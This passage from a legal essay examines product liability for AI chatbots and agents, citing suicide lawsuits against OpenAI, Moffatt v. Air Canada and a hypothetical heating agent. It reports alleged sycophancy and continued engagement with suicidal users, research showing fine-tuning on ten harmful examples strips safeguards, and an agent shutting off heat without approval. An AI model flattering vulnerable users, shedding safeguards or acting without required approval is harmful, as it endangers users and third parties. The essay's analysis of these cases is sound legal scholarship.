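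A Chinese court has also treated a chatbot as a service. In a case made public in January 2026, a chatbot gave a user false information about one of a university's campuses, then offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information turned out to be wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court applied a fault standard instead of strict product liability, found that the developer had taken reasonable care, and rejected the claim. It also held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on its developer's behalf.

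### What OpenAI should have built instead

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product under the consumer-expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

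Other families later sued. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes the suit over Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents blame his illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. A memorandum by lawyers for several families, filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), alleges design defects including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, a tendency to prolong conversations, and heightened sycophancy.

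OpenAI chose the memory feature and constant availability directly. Sycophancy is learned, but it can still depend on a choice that a lawyer can identify. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Adam Raine died before that update, so it didn't cause his death. But the episode shows that developers choose how much weight to give users' approval, just as they choose the penalty for late braking in P's case, and that an earlier release can serve as the alternative design.

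The Raines also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into about a week to launch GPT-4o before a rival Google product, and that it replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to keep talking. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. If that is true, the failure resembles the one on Card Sound Road, where Tesla's software detected the parked car but did not brake.

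The Raines propose age checks, parental controls, and a rule that ends any conversation about methods of self-harm as alternative designs. They argue that the rule is plainly feasible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Under *Ault*, the California decision on later repairs, the Raines can probably use those controls as evidence before a jury for their strict liability claim.

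Ending conversations has a cost similar to needless braking. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

| | People each week | Flagged |
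|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of suicidal intent | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| Everyone else | 798.8 million | 8.0 million |

Nearly nine in ten of the people flagged would be flagged wrongly, such as novelists, nurses and people grieving for a friend. Even some of those flagged correctly might be worse off if the conversation stopped. Showing a crisis line instead does little harm when the alarm is false, but OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines therefore need an alternative stronger than a phone number but less drastic than ending every flagged conversation. Ending a conversation only when the user asks for methods after repeated flags would considerably reduce the false alarms. Parental alerts would not cut anyone off, but they work only for children whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

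OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It said Adam had misused ChatGPT, broken its terms of use and worked around its safeguards. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that other causes contributed to his death.

The number of lawsuits has grown quickly, but the cases have made little progress in court. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve California cases and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines, who had the oldest case, opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI on October 14 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December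 1, describes one of the newer cases, brought by the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. No judge seems to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is a product under California law, and no jury has heard any of these cases.

### Safe compared with what

Judging chatbots by their overall safety record, as Geistfeld proposed for fleets of cars, would be very difficult. The lawyers' memorandum cites 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so if users are typical, roughly 9,500 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT changed that number by 1 percent in either direction, the difference would be about 95 deaths a year, which national statistics would not reveal. Chatbot use also has no unit equivalent to a mile driven, because ten minutes of talk about despair carries a different risk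 from ten minutes of help with spreadsheets.

It is also unclear which human standard of care a court should apply to a chatbot. A friend who says the wrong thing to a suicidal teenager is usually not liable, but a therapist who does so may be liable for malpractice. Sewell Setzer talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, so a therapist's standard seems fair in his case. Choosing a standard for ChatGPT is harder because it can act as a tutor, friend and doctor within an hour. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege the chatbot was effectively practicing medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication. The most sensible standard probably depends on the task, so a system asked for a medication schedule should either meet the standard for a person who writes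 one or refuse.

Without good statistics or an obvious human standard, plaintiffs have to rely on the transcripts. These are richer evidence than a car's log because they record what the user said as well as what the machine did. But they can't show what the same person would have done without the chatbot.

### The victim's own conduct and the terms of use

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, which broke the chain of causation. The main exception was for defendants such as hospitals and jails that had custody of the person. Judge Conway accepted that Character Technologies never had custody of Sewell Setzer. She still found that the defendants owed a duty, because by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

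A court that accepts such a duty has a good reason not to reduce damages on the ground that the victim committed the act. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient who had taken an overdose jumped from a hospital window. New Jersey's supreme court refused to let the hospital blame her, because preventing her from harming herself was part of its duty. If ChatGPT was defective because it responded dangerously to people in crisis, reducing the award because the user was in crisis would remove most of the protection for those users. Courts also judge a child's fault by what is reasonable for a child of that age.

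OpenAI can fairly reply that it isn't a hospital and never agreed to treat anyone. It can also contest causation, since a person with a long history of suicidal thoughts might have died anyway. That history should bear on causation but shouldn't count as the victim's fault. It can also help the family's case, because the safeguards were meant to protect people with such a history.

The argument from the terms of use is weaker. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm. But any misuse was foreseeable, because OpenAI should have expected teenagers to use ChatGPT. The memorandum cites a Pew report that the share of teenagers using it for schoolwork had doubled since 2023. Minors can also usually cancel contracts. New terms may not bind even adults. Courts are "inconsistent" on that question, law professor Eric Goldman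 told KQED in a report on a suit against another AI company, xAI. An age argument would have been especially hard for Character Technologies, because app stores rated its product suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024.

Ordinary comparative fault makes more sense when an adult relies on bad advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A jury could reasonably ask whether a careful person with his symptoms would have called a doctor, and reduce his damages if so. It should also consider how confident the advice sounded, because a model trained to please its users may have contributed to the lack of caution that OpenAI would blame him for.

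Neither defense works against someone who never used the product. In February 2026, a shooter killed and injured people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco that April. They allege that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence but did not tell the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) reports that later suits allege public relations executives overrode the safety team's advice to report the account, and that OpenAI disputes this.

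OpenAI's natural defense is that the shooter was far more to blame. Under the apportionment Restatement, though, a defendant who fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional attack is also jointly liable for the attacker's share. Not all states follow this rule, and the families must first prove that OpenAI had a duty to act. But, as in *Benavides*, a jury could blame the company for a human decision without judging the trained model.

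The same conversations can lead to both kinds of claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state suit concerns her death, and a federal suit by Soelberg's estate concerns his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve all the issues (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In his estate's case, a jury could compare Soelberg's conduct with OpenAI's, but his mother did nothing that would reduce her estate's award.

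### From the model's developer to the business that uses it

OpenAI both trains its models and runs ChatGPT. With many other chatbots, one company trains a general model, another adapts it or puts it into an app, and a customer uses the app.

A customer will usually make a claim first against the business they dealt with. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars for negligent misrepresentation. The passenger didn't have to find out whether the model, the instructions or an outdated web page had caused the error.

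American businesses that deploy agents can face similar claims. Gabison and Xian describe two from employment law. A business may be liable for negligent selection if it picked an unsuitable agent, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent's work. Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision fits better when an agent recruits other agents, since no person at the business chose those agents.

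A plaintiff can use section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, which covers component suppliers, against the company that trained the model. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in building the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. So a company that sells sound bolts doesn't have to check every machine that customers build with them.

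Garcia used this rule against Google. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied specialized computing without which the app could not have existed. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed, but said it would not have been enough that Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model Google had described publicly. Because the case settled, Garcia never had to prove her allegations.

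The integration rule can expose model developers to liability for helping customers use their models safely. A developer that sends engineers to help a hospital set up a chatbot safely may be participating substantially, while one that sells access without asking how it will be used probably isn't. Courts could reduce this problem by giving more weight to the other half of the rule, which covers components that are themselves defective. If a model reliably encourages delusions in any app that uses it, the model is defective, and the developer's distance from the app shouldn't matter. A business that substitutes a model for a crisis counselor is the better defendant if the model is dangerous only in that use.

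### Changing the model after delivery

A supplier can also defend itself by showing that someone substantially modified the product after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though the manufacturer knew about such modifications. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people of the danger of removing a guard. Other states give more weight to whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the change.

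Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, can weaken or remove the model's safeguards, much like cutting a hole in a safety gate. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened them, though less.

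The two results should lead to different legal outcomes. Someone who deliberately trains away a model's refusals resembles the employer in *Robinson*. A dentist's office that fine-tunes a model on appointment records has done what the developer invited it to do, and may not know that it damaged anything. Since this research is public, a developer that sells fine-tuning should expect the damage. It could retest each customer's version before making it available, or at least warn the customer to retest it.

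### The agent that turned off the heat

Most businesses change an agent by rewriting its instructions. Suppose developer M supplies an agent that controls heating in apartment buildings. Under its standard instructions, it asks the superintendent before turning off the heat in any apartment. Business B, which manages the buildings, gets tired of the requests and tells the agent to save energy in vacant apartments without asking. One freezing night, the agent wrongly infers that an apartment is vacant because nobody has used hot water for a week. It turns off the heat, a pipe bursts, and water ruins $200,000 of stock in the shop below.

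The damage is physical, which helps the shop owner's claim. If the agent had made a bad purchase instead, the loss would be purely financial, and the parties would often be limited to what their contracts provide.

An investigator can rerun that night with different instructions and models. One rerun isn't enough, because a language model's behavior can vary between trials even with the same prompt, as Gabison and Xian note. Suppose 1,000 runs of each combination produce these results:

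| Runs in which the agent turned off the heat without asking | Standard instructions | B's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The model M supplied | 3 | 400 |
| A safer model M had ready | 1 | 40 |

Restoring the standard instructions would have prevented 397 of the 400 failures. Supplying the safer model would have prevented 360. Each change would probably have saved the shop's stock, so both B and M can be causes of the loss. The two reductions add up to far more than 100 percent, which means that a jury can't read the parties' shares of responsibility off the table. It has to consider what each of them knew and how easily each could have acted:

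- B could have kept the approval step, or set the thermostats never to go below 50 degrees. The second option costs almost nothing and works whatever the agent decides.
- M could have installed the safer model, built in a minimum temperature, or displayed a warning when a customer removed the approval step.
- The superintendent, who was the agent's user, could have noticed the apartment in a nightly summary, but only by reading a long list late in the evening.
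- The shop's owner could have done little except keep the stock off the floor.

B should bear most of the loss, because it removed a check that worked and ignored a nearly free substitute. M will argue that the new instructions were a substantial modification. That argument is weak if M gave customers a text box for writing them, and stronger if B had to bypass a technical restriction. M's share should depend heavily on whether it knew that customers often removed the approval step.

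Suppose the jury assigns 70 percent to B and 30 percent to M. M's contract with B may contain an indemnity clause, in which B promises to cover any claim arising from B's instructions. The shop's owner never signed that contract, so the owner can still collect $60,000 from M. M then recovers that amount from B, which ends up paying the full $200,000. If B is insolvent and cannot reimburse M, M bears its own share. Many states also require very clear wording to enforce a promise to cover someone else's negligence.

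Gabison and Xian see a case for such contracts, because a developer can't anticipate everything its customers will do and may not want to take on a risk it can't measure. They also say courts and legislators must first make clear who is liable when there is no contract, so the parties know what they are bargaining over. The clause also weakens M's reason to install the safer model, since M's customers pay for the failures. B could insist on that model or demand a lower price, but only if B knows the model exists.

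Mukherjee and Chang imagine a longer chain, in which a user asks an agent for a report on market trends and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer supplied a general tool, so each can say that the software made the decision. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map who influenced which step. This is simpler in the heating case, because B's edit is dated and probably records who made it. If a developer kept no record of the messages between its agents, the mapping would be much harder, and a court could reasonably hold that against the developer.

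### Attempts to write the rules down

The federal AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the first question in *Garcia*. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. A business that deploys a system would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on its terms of use.

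This division works well for the dentist's office, because the developer would normally remain liable. It works less well for B, whose liability could depend on whether a court considers one rewritten sentence a substantial modification. If so, B is treated as a developer; otherwise, the shop's owner may have to rely on an ordinary negligence claim against B under state law. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

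The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024, with Mark Geistfeld as its reporter, or lead drafter. It is writing "Principles", which recommend what the law should be, instead of a Restatement, which makes sense because there are so few court decisions to summarize. Courts would be free to ignore the Principles, but judges have often followed the institute's work on product liability, and a judge facing the kind of question Conway faced could consult them. The institute does not appear to have approved a final text.

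Dickinson, as a critic of new AI statutes, would presumably prefer this kind of guidance to the AI LEAD Act, since judges could adjust it case by case. But they can do that only if cases reach judgment, and the defendants in *Garcia* settled before judgment.
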